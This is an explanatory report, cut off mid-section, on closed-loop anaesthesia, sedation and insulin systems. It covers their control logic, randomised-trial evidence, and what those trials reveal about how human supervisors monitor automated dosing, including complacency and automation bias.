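# What closed-loop anaesthesia, sedation and insulin delivery show about human oversight of autonomous systems

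## What is a closed-loop drug delivery system, and what is left for the human to do?

A closed-loop drug delivery system is a medical device that measures some quantity in a patient and automatically adjusts a drug dose to bring that quantity towards a target. Anaesthetists use such devices to keep patients unconscious during surgery, and people with diabetes wear them to control their blood glucose. A clinician, or the patient, supervises and can take over. Few other autonomous machines have been tested in randomised trials or are subject to legally required reporting of problems, so these devices are useful for studying what human supervision achieves and where it fails.

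*Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia* (Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues, 2020) dates the first experiments with closed-loop anaesthesia to more than 65 years before its publication. Progress was slow for a long time, partly because anaesthetists had no good measure of how deeply a patient was asleep. In the mid-1990s they got one, the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity. A BIS of 100 means fully awake, 0 means no brain activity, and 40 to 60 is the usual range for general anaesthesia. Researchers could now use the index to control a pump filled with propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic that sedates at low doses and can stop a patient's breathing at higher ones.

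### The parts of the loop

Every closed-loop drug delivery system has a target, a sensor, a control algorithm, a pump (or a valve, or a vaporiser) and a patient. Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, compare it to a car's cruise control, which measures speed and adjusts engine power to hold the speed the driver chose. A hill is a disturbance, meaning something outside the loop that pushes the measurement away from the target. A surgeon's incision has the same effect during an operation, and for a person with diabetes the disturbance is usually a meal.

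The Japanese company Nihon Kohden makes a system that controls three anaesthetic drugs at once. *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), from Japan's device regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), describes how it works. One monitor computes BIS. Another sends four small electrical pulses to a nerve and counts the muscle twitches that follow, a count that drops from four to zero as a muscle relaxant takes effect. Both monitors send their readings by cable to an ordinary computer. Its software keeps a curve for each patient that relates the estimated concentration of propofol at its site of action to BIS, and updates the curve as readings come in. It uses the curve to find the concentration that should hold BIS at its target, converts that into an infusion rate, and sends the rate to the syringe pump. The propofol changes the patient's BIS, which the monitor measures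 again to start the next cycle.

The software adjusts the muscle relaxant to the twitch count in much the same way. The painkiller, remifentanil, is harder to dose because no monitor reliably measures pain in an unconscious patient. The software calculates its dose indirectly, using the known tendency of remifentanil and the drug that keeps the patient unconscious to strengthen each other.

### A worked example

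A much simpler controller shows the arithmetic. Both the controller and the patient here are invented. The target is BIS 50, the base rate of propofol is 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), and the rule adds 2 µg/kg/min for every BIS point above target and subtracts 2 for every point below:

rate = 100 + 2 × (BIS reading − 50)

A reading of 60 is 10 points too high, so the rule adds 20 and the pump runs at 120. A reading of 40 would lower the rate to 80. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error.

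Suppose that each extra 20 µg/kg/min lowers this patient's BIS by 10 points, and that the surgeon's first cut raises BIS by 10 and keeps it there. If propofol worked instantly, the loop would settle at a BIS of 55 and a rate of 110 µg/kg/min. The rule gives 110 at a BIS of 55, and the extra 10 µg/kg/min lowers BIS from 60 to 55. BIS would never return to 50, because the rule gives extra drug only while some error remains. Many working systems therefore add a term that grows for as long as the error lasts and another that responds to how fast the error is changing, a design called proportional-integral-derivative control. Others use a mathematical model of the patient to predict how the measurement will change.

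Propofol takes time to reach the brain, though, and the monitor takes time to compute BIS. Suppose each change in the infusion rate affects the BIS reading one cycle late. The table shows the results for the same patient and then for one who is a fifth more sensitive to the drug.

| Cycle | BIS, first patient | Rate | BIS, more sensitive patient | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
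| 2 | 50 | 100 | 48 | 96 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 62.4 | 124.8 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 45.1 | 90.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 65.9 | 131.7 |

The first patient's reading swings between 50 and 60 throughout the surgery, and in the more sensitive patient the swings grow. This happens even though the sensor is accurate and the pump follows the rule exactly. Real drug effects build up and fade gradually, so real swings are gentler, but designers still have to plan for both delay and differences between patients.

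A false reading is worse. Suppose the patient's true BIS is 50, but electrical noise from the surgeon's cautery, a tool that seals blood vessels with current, makes the monitor report a steady 80. The rule raises the rate to 160 µg/kg/min, and the patient's true BIS sinks to 20 while the screen still reads 80. A cap on the dose may not help, because 160 µg/kg/min is 9.6 mg/kg/hour, which is within the usual range of 4 to 10 for maintaining anaesthesia in the Japanese labelling that PMDA reproduces. A falsely low reading is dangerous too. If the reading sticks at 40, the pump slows to 80 µg/kg/min and the patient drifts towards waking.

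Cautery noise is a known weakness of BIS. In the Japanese company's trial, the anaesthetist judged the depth of sedation whenever the monitor's signal-quality score fell below 80. The loop has only one number for depth. A supervisor is there largely because they have some sense of whether that number is believable and can also consider blood pressure, heart rate, movement and the progress of the operation.

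### Who supervises, and what they still decide

**General anaesthesia** has the best-qualified supervisor of the three settings, an anaesthetist who is in the room throughout. With the Nihon Kohden system, the anaesthetist first decides whether the patient is suitable. PMDA excluded patients with the most severe illness, those having heart or major vessel surgery, those whom the team will deliberately cool, and pregnant women, because such patients need unusual dosing and the trial had not covered them. The anaesthetist can also split the work, for instance by running the muscle relaxant by hand while the software handles the other two drugs. Someone must also load the pumps correctly. In the company's trial, staff had set up the painkiller and muscle relaxant pumps in reverse order for one patient in the automated group, a mistake that BIS cannot quickly reveal.

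During the operation the anaesthetist's task is to notice when automatic control is failing, understand what dose the patient has been getting, and switch to manual control. The foreseeable failures the company listed for PMDA include lost communication with the monitors or pumps, a crash of the software or computer, and a fault in a pump or monitor, but not a false BIS reading that looks plausible. In each of the listed cases an alarm or message appears, and if the fault persists the anaesthetist controls the pumps manually.

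PMDA was wary of any suggestion that the machine replaces the doctor. The company had applied under the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software", but after the review the product was called "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia". The company had also cited Japan's shortage of anaesthetists, with about 11,700 for about 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year. PMDA replied that the system was unlikely to shorten working hours, because an anaesthetist still has to supervise it.

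AMED, the Japanese agency that funded the research, dates the commercial launch to July 2023. Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA*, give the product's current name as AsisTIVA and its target as BIS 45. They called it the only automated program of its kind to have reached practical and commercial use, and three Japanese universities were certified to use it at that point. Hospitals still seem to be buying software of this type. In July 2026, the Japan Organization of Occupational Health and Safety invited bids for one set in its notice *Control software for general anesthesia machines and syringe pumps*.

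A more widespread form of automation controls inhaled anaesthetics. GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control, a feature of its Aisys CS2 anaesthesia machine, measures the oxygen and anaesthetic gas at the end of each breath out, then adjusts the gas mixer and vaporiser to hold both at levels the clinician has set. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for adults in March 2022, according to the agency's *Et Control*. It was on sale in Europe from 2010, and Brusco (2022) put its reach at more than 100 countries. The system controls the concentration of anaesthetic, not the brain's response to it, so the anaesthetist still judges how much each patient needs. In TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, an October interview, the cardiac anaesthetist Shahid Ali says clinicians set a target adjusted for the patient's age and the automation disengages if conditions become unsafe.

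Ali also mentions target-controlled infusion, which is common outside the United States but lacks FDA approval. It is an open-loop system, though it is easy to mistake for a closed loop because the pump changes its own rate to reach a drug concentration the clinician has chosen. The pump calculates that concentration from a model of the average patient and has no sensor to check it.

**Procedural sedation** keeps a patient drowsy and comfortable during a procedure such as a colonoscopy. The supervisor is a nurse or physician who may not have specialist training in anaesthesia. The patient breathes unaided, so too much propofol is a more immediate threat than it is to a patient on a ventilator. The supervisor decides how deep the sedation should be and, most importantly, what to do if breathing slows.

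Targets are correspondingly lighter. Zaouter and colleagues describe a 1998 study of 10 patients having leg surgery under spinal block, with an average target BIS of 64, and a 2002 study of 16 colonoscopy patients, with an average target of 80. No patient in either study stopped breathing, but 26 patients are far too few to rule out a rare event. In the colonoscopy study, clinicians had to bring patients to the chosen level by hand, and the loop then kept them there 75% of the time. A later system from Zaouter's own group also tracked breathing rate and blood oxygen, and warned the clinician of trouble with either. These were research devices. The best-known commercial machine, Sedasys, left the market in 2016.

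**Closed-loop insulin delivery** takes place outside the hospital. The sensor, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) worn on the body, estimates glucose every few minutes. An algorithm adjusts the background flow of insulin from a small pump, typically every 5 to 10 minutes. The patient or a parent supervises the system day and night, for years.

Most current insulin systems are "hybrid", meaning that the user still has to tell the system about meals. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues, 2020) explains that users also count carbohydrates, take insulin before eating, change the pump's tubing every two or three days, replace sensors and plan for exercise. They also have to recognise when to stop relying on the loop. If glucose is high and the body is producing ketones, acids that build up when insulin runs short, the user should switch to manual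 mode and treat the problem more aggressively than the algorithm would.

Delay matters even more in insulin delivery than in anaesthesia, because insulin takes time to absorb from under the skin. A user who sees high glucose may take an extra dose by hand when the algorithm has already responded to the same reading. Both doses then take effect, and glucose falls too low. A late mealtime dose can also make glucose fall too low. Some dose calculators count the user's earlier doses but not the insulin the loop has added, so Boughton and colleagues advise reducing or skipping a late dose.

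MiniMed (2026), formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, put its small Flex pump on sale in the United States in June and began shipping it across Europe on 17 November. The same algorithm runs in the company's older 780G and in the Fit, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin. The FDA cleared the Fit in November for people aged seven and over with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses these alongside Insulet's Omnipod, Tandem's Mobi and Beta Bionics' Mint. The FDA has also cleared a tubeless version of the Mobi, but Griffith (2026), in *Tandem Diabetes Wins FDA Nod for Tubeless Mobi, Enters Crowded Patch-Pump Race*, expects it to be competing with its rivals in 2027.

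Users and clinicians have fewer and fewer settings to adjust on these devices. For MiniMed's algorithm, Bellini and her co-host recommend a glucose target of 100 mg/dL and a setting that treats each insulin dose as active for two hours, with exceptions for frail older adults. The main setting left to tune is then the carbohydrate ratio, the amount of food that one unit of insulin covers. Users may also no longer need to announce meals. In October, Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discussed a first trial of MiniMed's next algorithm, Vivera, in which 24 adults announced no meals for part of the time. The early results were encouraging, but a nine-week trial of this size provides little evidence about rare failures.

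### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automation classify these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can notice and stop it in time.

Clinical decision support is the familiar in-the-loop case in anaesthesia. The software flags a problem or suggests a treatment, and the feedback loop stays "open", as Seger and Cannesson put it, until the clinician closes it. AsisTIVA and End-tidal Control put the anaesthetist on the loop because they change doses without prior approval. Closed-loop sedation also puts the nurse or physician on the loop, but they have less training than an anaesthetist and probably less time to respond, because the patient's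 airway is unprotected.

With automated insulin delivery, the user's role changes through the day. At meals the user is in the loop, because the mealtime dose depends on what they enter. Between meals the user is on the loop, occasionally checking a phone. During sleep the user is out of the loop unless an alarm wakes them or a parent. The device and its algorithm may be identical throughout. So "human on the loop" describes what a person could do, even if nobody is watching when it matters.

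### Four ways supervision can weaken

In its non-binding guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the FDA warns that a user's role can shift from active to passive, and defines four hazards that may follow. These are risks for designers to consider, and the definitions do not include how often any of them occurs.

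- **Complacency** is monitoring technology "less regularly or with less vigilance" because one suspects error less and believes more strongly in its accuracy.
- **Automation bias** is the tendency to "give greater belief to information from automation technology without verification".
- **Loss of situational awareness** is a reduction in the user's awareness of the state of the patient or the technology, because a device has automated the clinical decisions and carries them out.
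- **Skill degradation** is a reduction of "decision-making and execution ability", which can lead to forgetting, when automation consistently makes the clinical choices.

Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse, but the false reading of 80 in the worked example shows the difference. A complacent anaesthetist does not look at the screen for ten minutes, while one with automation bias looks, sees 80, and concludes that the patient needs more propofol. Looking more often remedies complacency, but it does not help with automation bias if the anaesthetist looks only at the screen.

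An anaesthetist who has lost situational awareness may find the reading odd but not know that the pump has gone from 100 to 160, or how long ago, and so cannot tell how much drug is already in the patient. Skill degradation becomes apparent only after the anaesthetist has worked out what is wrong and switched the automation off. The patient then depends on someone who can run the pumps by hand. The company's emergency plan for AsisTIVA also ends in manual control if a fault does not clear.

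## Do closed-loop systems control drugs better than people do?

Closed-loop systems keep BIS, blood pressure and glucose within set limits for longer than people working by hand. Most trials measure this as time in range, the share of an operation or a day that the controlled quantity spends within those limits. The evidence that patients end up healthier is much weaker. The trials also contain very little information about the supervisors, who were often experts and whose attention researchers seldom measured.

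### Depth of anaesthesia

In April 2026 the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* published a meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues of 17 trials, with 1,898 patients in total, that compared closed-loop systems with clinicians who adjusted the anaesthetic by hand. Eichhorn (2026) reports in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* that closed loops increased the time BIS spent within 10 points of its target by 17.6%. Patients on closed loops spent less time with BIS below 40, where anaesthesia is deeper than they need, and about the same time with it above 60, where they may be close to waking. Propofol use did not differ between the two groups.

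The 17.6% increase in time on target is almost certainly in percentage points. If the manual groups were on target 60% of the time, a rise of 17.6 percentage points would bring that to 77.6%, while a relative rise of 17.6% would bring it to about 70.6%. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts the gain at about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour procedure, and 17.6% of 120 minutes is 21 minutes. The article also gives the fall in time below 40 as 17.2%, which is close to the 17.6% gain. Time below, within and above the range must add up to 100%, so the two figures should match in percentage points if time above 60 hardly changed.

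Individual trials vary widely around that average. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (2020), Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues ran three loops at once on patients aged 60 or over in a Brussels hospital. One adjusted propofol and remifentanil to BIS, another gave fluid according to how much blood the heart pumped with each beat, and the third set the ventilator. Among the 89 patients who stayed in the trial, BIS was between 40 and 60 for a median of 84% of the time with the loops and 56% with manual control. Most of the difference came from deeper anaesthesia, as BIS was below 40 for 29% of the time in the manual group and 10% in the automated group.

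Other trials found smaller gains. *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion of Propofol* (2021), a trial of 204 patients over 50, reported 84% with the loop and 74% by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, reported 84% and 80% at three Chinese hospitals and described their loop as only slightly better. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* reported 80% and 74%.

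The four loops scored between 80% and 84%, while the people scored from 56% to 80%. The machine's advantage seems to depend mostly on how well the manual group did. Liu and colleagues allowed only experienced anaesthetists to take part, and their patients were fairly healthy and no older than 65, which may explain why the gap in their study was so small.

Closed-loop systems do better partly because they adjust the drug more often than anaesthetists, who have other things to do. The Brussels loop changed its propofol target 24 times an hour, compared with 5 under manual control, and the Chinese loop 32 times, compared with 7. Medical Dialogues also suggests that anaesthetists keep patients deeper than necessary because they worry more about a patient waking up, which would explain why the gains come mainly from less time below 40.

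Designers can build the same bias into software. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, tested the AsisTIVA software, which does not lower propofol below a minimum concentration, to reduce the risk of the patient waking. One patient's BIS was often too low even at that minimum.

Nagata and colleagues randomly assigned 120 patients at five Japanese hospitals to automatic or manual control of the drugs for sedation, pain control and muscle relaxation. Anaesthesia was adequate, meaning all three effects were within limits at once, for 87% of the operation with the software and 65% by hand. Pain control was almost perfect in both groups, so the gap came from sedation and muscle relaxation. Muscle relaxation counted as adequate only when the monitor showed exactly one twitch. The researchers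 acknowledge that not every operation needs such steady relaxation, so some of the 22-point gap reflects precision that many patients would not have needed.

In the trial, Nagata and colleagues set out to show only that the software was no more than 5 percentage points worse than anaesthetists. They say they chose this modest aim to avoid worrying anaesthetists, some of whom might fear for their jobs if such systems became practical. The results would have supported a claim that the software was better.

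In a French trial of burn surgery, a closed loop controlled only remifentanil, using an index of the body's response to pain that a monitor computes from heart rhythm. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports that BIS was on target for 37% of the time in the automated group and 43% in the manual group. This is not evidence against automatic control of BIS, because anaesthetists adjusted propofol by hand in both groups. The difference could also easily be chance (p = 0.62). In both groups, BIS was below 40 for more than half the time, which shows how deep anaesthesia can get when people follow written BIS rules by hand.

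The remifentanil loop itself had mixed results. Patients in the automated group received 18% less of the drug. Among patients whose heart rate or blood pressure went outside safe limits, the median time outside them was 4.2% of the operation in the automated group and 19.4% in the manual group. But automation did not reduce the number of patients affected, which was 12 of 26 in the automated group and 8 of 26 in the manual group. It also did not keep the pain index in range for longer, as the median was 46% of the time in both groups.

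### Do patients recover better?

Joosten and colleagues hoped that steadier control would protect older patients' thinking after surgery. One week later, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group (p = 0.033). But the two groups had started with somewhat different scores. The investigators agreed in a reply to critics, *Impact of Closed-loop Anesthesia on Cognitive Function*, that the most valid analysis would adjust for that difference. The adjusted benefit was 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6), and they accepted that automated control may have had no effect on cognitive recovery.

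The 2021 trial of 204 patients found cognitive disorders in 13% of the closed-loop group and 16% of the manual group. The relative risk was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.57, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a substantial harm. The clearest benefit for patients in the 2026 meta-analysis is that clinicians could remove the breathing tube sooner, but only by 1.7 minutes on average.

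### Blood pressure

Norepinephrine raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, and clinicians often have to adjust the dose many times during and after major surgery. In *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion*, Joosten's group randomly assigned 30 patients having abdominal surgery to automatic or manual control. Blood pressure was more than 10% below the patient's usual level for 1.6% of the operation under automatic control and 15.4% under manual control.

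*Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) then tested the method in intensive care, where nurses normally adjust the drug. For two hours after surgery, 53 patients had a target mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) of 80 to 90 mmHg. The loop kept patients in that range 80% of the time, compared with 42% for the nurses. The investigators point out that the target was higher than usual, so the nurses may have aimed lower out of habit. Length of stay did not differ, but the trial was too small and too short to show much about recovery.

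Meta-analyses also favour closed loops. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024) examined 32 trials in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* and found that norepinephrine loops cut the time outside the blood pressure target by 14.9 percentage points. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes, and most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. Loops that deliver anaesthetic seem to steady blood pressure much less. In *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a review of 20 studies, blood pressure was under control 88.2% of the time with these loops and 85.1% of the time with manual control.

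### Insulin

The 2019 International Diabetes Closed Loop (iDCL) trial did the most to establish automated insulin delivery. It followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. The closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group, who used a pump and a separate glucose sensor, stayed at 59%. Later trials found a similar benefit in young children. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 2023 trial of the same product line, Tandem's Control-IQ, in 102 children aged two to five. Time in range rose by 12.4 percentage points more with the closed-loop system than with standard care, a difference of about three hours a day.

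*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) is the main recent trial in type 2 diabetes. It compared an updated Control-IQ with existing insulin treatment in 319 adults over 13 weeks. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points in the automated group and 0.3 in the control group. Both groups wore glucose sensors, so the sensors alone cannot explain the difference. Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports an investigator's view that this was the first randomised trial to show such benefits in a large group with type 2 diabetes. An earlier trial, *Automated insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, had no control group. According to ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic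 events* (2025), Tandem ran the 2025 trial itself. The ACP article also cites a commentary warning that users will need to be attentive and able to solve problems when something goes wrong.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, found that automated delivery cut the time people spent with high glucose by about five hours a day. Time with low glucose fell by only 1.6 minutes a day, which could be chance. Low glucose is the more immediate danger, as waking is during surgery, but the loops mainly reduced high glucose here and overly deep anaesthesia in the BIS results. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* that most of these studies are small.

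Results for systems that do not need meal announcements depend heavily on how researchers test them. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp where 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes tried three versions of an open-source system for three days each. On average, their glucose was in range about 80% to 83% of the time with each version, including the one with no meal announcements. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 17 adults ate a standard meal without taking or announcing a mealtime dose. Over eight hours, their glucose was in range only 49% of the time with a faster insulin and 40% with a standard one. The two studies used different algorithms, but the measurement period probably matters too. The three-day periods included nights, when nobody eats and control is easier, while the eight-hour test was built around a single lunch.

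Automation without meal announcements may help most where usual treatment works poorly. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 20 days on a fully closed loop and 20 on their usual insulin. Time in range was 53% with the loop and 38% without it. One person had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in glucose, during the closed-loop period while the algorithm was not running. It is fair not to blame the algorithm, but this is the trial's most interesting event for a study of supervision, because a person who relies on a loop also has to cope when it stops.

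Closed-loop insulin can also help surgical patients. In *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, a study of 45 people, daytime glucose was in range 73% of the time with the loop and 55% without it.

### What time in range leaves out

Trials usually measure time in range with the same sensor that controls the drug. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues, for example, used blood pressure readings from one monitor both to run their loop and to judge it. If a BIS monitor stuck at 50, a trial that relied on it would record perfect control whatever the patient's true state. HbA1c is more convincing in this respect because it comes from a separate blood test.

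An average can also hide a dangerous episode. A patient who is out of range for 16% of a three-hour operation spends about 29 minutes there. That time could be many brief excursions just past the limit or one continuous period at a BIS of 20.

The closed-loop results reflect the supervisor's work as well as the machine's. In the Brussels trial, anaesthetists could override the loop's dose limits to keep BIS on target, and some did. Time after an override still counted towards the closed-loop group's time in range. This makes sense for measuring how well a machine and a good anaesthetist perform together, but it doesn't show how the same machine would perform with a tired or inattentive supervisor.

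Supervision was often better than a hospital could normally provide. Three investigators expert in the Brussels system handled all of its closed-loop cases, while other staff treated the manual group. Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the comparison, but note that nobody else had yet learned to run all three loops at once. In the intensive care trial an investigator stayed with the patients for safety, and in the burn trial an engineer stood by in case the software failed. Joosten and two colleagues also had a financial stake as part-owners of Sironis, the company that developed the norepinephrine loop.

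Joosten and colleagues also excluded the most severely ill patients, and the AsisTIVA trial excluded high-risk groups. These patients are more likely to need a supervisor who notices that the usual dose is wrong.

Almost none of these trials studied the supervisors. Liu and colleagues conclude that their loop reduces anaesthetists' workload, but they counted changes to the pump and did not study what the anaesthetists did with the time saved, such as whether they watched the patient more or less closely. Finding out would require data on where supervisors look, how soon they notice a fault and what they do next. Comparing different supervisors using the same machine would also help. The Sedasys trial at least tested its machine with teams who had no anaesthetic training.

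### The rule of three

Even a trial that recorded every fault would provide little evidence about rare ones. If closed loops treated half of the patients in the 2026 meta-analysis, about 950 people, and no fault caused serious harm, the true risk of such harm could still be well above zero.

If each patient has the same independent chance *p* of such harm, the probability that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is, by convention, the one that would produce this result 5% of the time:

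(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 950 patients the upper limit is 3/950, or about 1 in 320. At that rate, Japan's 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year would harm roughly 7,500 people. The true number could be far lower, but 950 uneventful operations cannot rule out one that high. Joosten and colleagues saw no adverse events related to their closed-loop systems in 45 patients, which rules out only risks above about 1 in 15. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without an event.

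There is even less evidence on supervisors, because an operation shows whether they catch faults only if one occurs. Suppose the machine develops a serious fault in 1 operation in 100. A trial of 950 patients would then include about ten faults. If the supervisors caught all ten, the trial would report no harm. But the true chance of missing a fault could still be as high as 26%, because a supervisor who misses that many would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 faults, all caught, or some 30,000 operations at this fault rate. Researchers can collect 300 faults much sooner by staging them in a simulator.

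## Do clinicians stay vigilant when the machine adjusts the dose?

Anaesthetists seem to look at the depth-of-anaesthesia monitor less often when a closed loop is adjusting the drugs. We mostly don't know whether they are also slower to notice trouble, because experiments that stage faults during closed-loop anaesthesia are very hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from workload studies, simulations designed to test something else, and other medical work that has been partly automated.

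### Two predictions

Optimists predict that automation will free the anaesthetist to attend to the patient. Kuck and Johnson argue, in an editorial cited by Hureau and colleagues in their burn surgery trial, that automation should cut workload so that anaesthetists can concentrate on more important things.

Anaesthetists can run out of attention. Sato, Miyashita and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Mental Workload on the Performance of Anesthesiologists during Induction*, had 22 anaesthetists start a simulated general anaesthetic while doing a two-digit addition every five seconds. When they also had to treat an unexpected abnormal heart rhythm, the board-certified anaesthetists got 74% of the sums right and still scored 4 out of 4 on the key actions the researchers checked. Residents, who were still in training, got 37% of the sums right and averaged 2.7 on the key actions. A machine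 that took over some of the work would presumably help the residents most.

The pessimistic prediction is that anaesthetists will know less about the patient's state when a machine adjusts the dose, because making the adjustments keeps them informed. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, built from their recent predictions and decisions. This picture takes time to build, so some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching has a poorer picture and must act on very little information if the automation suddenly fails.

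Bainbridge also drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to monitor for rare faults, although alarms cause problems of their own and someone still has to notice when they stop working.

An operating theatre is busier than a vigilance laboratory, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly, but a busy supervisor can still become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The FDA lists complacency and automation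 bias as separate hazards, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

Both predictions imply that the anaesthetist will watch the loop less, but they differ over where the attention goes instead and whether the anaesthetist would still notice a fault. An anaesthetist who uses the time to watch the patient and the surgery might catch a false BIS reading sooner than one who stares at the BIS monitor, but one who uses it for paperwork probably would not.

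Both predictions could also be right at different times. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails, because people have lost situation awareness by then. If so, a closed loop could improve the average operation but make the worst ones worse.

### What anaesthetists do while the loop runs

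One French randomised trial did measure anaesthetists' attention, during vascular or thoracic surgery on 36 patients. A closed loop adjusted the propofol and remifentanil for half of the patients, and anaesthetists adjusted the drugs by hand for the other half. An independent observer noted each time the anaesthetist looked at the BIS monitor or the controller. Anaesthetists with the loop looked less often and made far fewer manual adjustments. BIS was between 40 and 60 for 94% of the time with the loop, compared with 74% by hand.

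The investigators interpreted this as a lighter workload, which is reasonable because someone setting the dose by hand has to look at the monitor. But the FDA defines complacency largely as watching the technology less, so counting glances cannot distinguish a lighter workload from complacency.

Closed loops do not always save work. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controlled four drugs during heart surgery. It kept blood pressure within 20% of its target 79% of the time, compared with 66% under manual control, but it needed extensive preparation and continuous oversight. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and then also had to check the computer.

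Felippe and colleagues reviewed closed-loop systems that raise blood pressure, where the evidence on supervisors is no better. Researchers often describe the burden of overrides, the handling of alarms and the time people take to take control, but seldom measure them. Felippe and colleagues call for future studies to report how often and why people took over, and how quickly they responded to alarms.

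Usability tests show only whether people can operate the device. In *Usability Evaluation of a Duel Closed-Loop Anesthesia System*, Ansermino, West and colleagues gave 15 users, nearly all of them anaesthetists, a brief introduction to a system that controls propofol and remifentanil. The users then attempted 18 safety-critical tasks and 12 administrative ones. Everyone completed all the tasks, and for 17 of the 18 safety-critical ones, more than 90% of users needed no help. The exception was identifying an infusion rate, where 23% needed help. The test found 23 usability problems. But the users carried out tasks on request, so the test did not measure whether they would notice, two hours into an uneventful operation, that something needed doing.

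### Twenty anaesthetists and a secret closed loop

Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, put anaesthetists and a closed loop that gave intravenous fluid together in a simulated emergency. The loop relied mainly on pulse-pressure variation, which is how much the strength of the pulse changes as a ventilator inflates the lungs. This variation increases when the patient is short of fluid.

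Eleven residents and nine senior anaesthetists each spent an hour managing a computer-simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later they repeated the simulation, but their fluid orders had no effect and a closed-loop system secretly gave the fluid instead. The drugs they ordered still worked as normal.

With the loop, the patient received the first fluid about six minutes earlier, and 2.9 litres in total instead of 2.0. The lowest cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute, averaged 4.8 litres with the loop and 3.6 without it. Results also varied much less between anaesthetists when they used the loop. Everyone did the loop version second, but practice probably made little difference, because the lowest output was also 4.8 litres when the loop ran with no anaesthetist. A bigger concern is that the researchers used the same patient data to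 design the loop and part of the simulator, which may have favoured the loop.

The experiment is reasonable early evidence that a loop can replace fluid faster and more consistently than anaesthetists do, but it provides almost no evidence about how well they monitor one. The anaesthetists thought they were giving the fluid themselves both times, so they had no reason to relax and trust a machine. They were still making the decisions that, in Bainbridge's account, keep an operator informed. Five minutes into the bleeding, the researchers also told them that the blood loss was heavy, so they did not have to discover it themselves.

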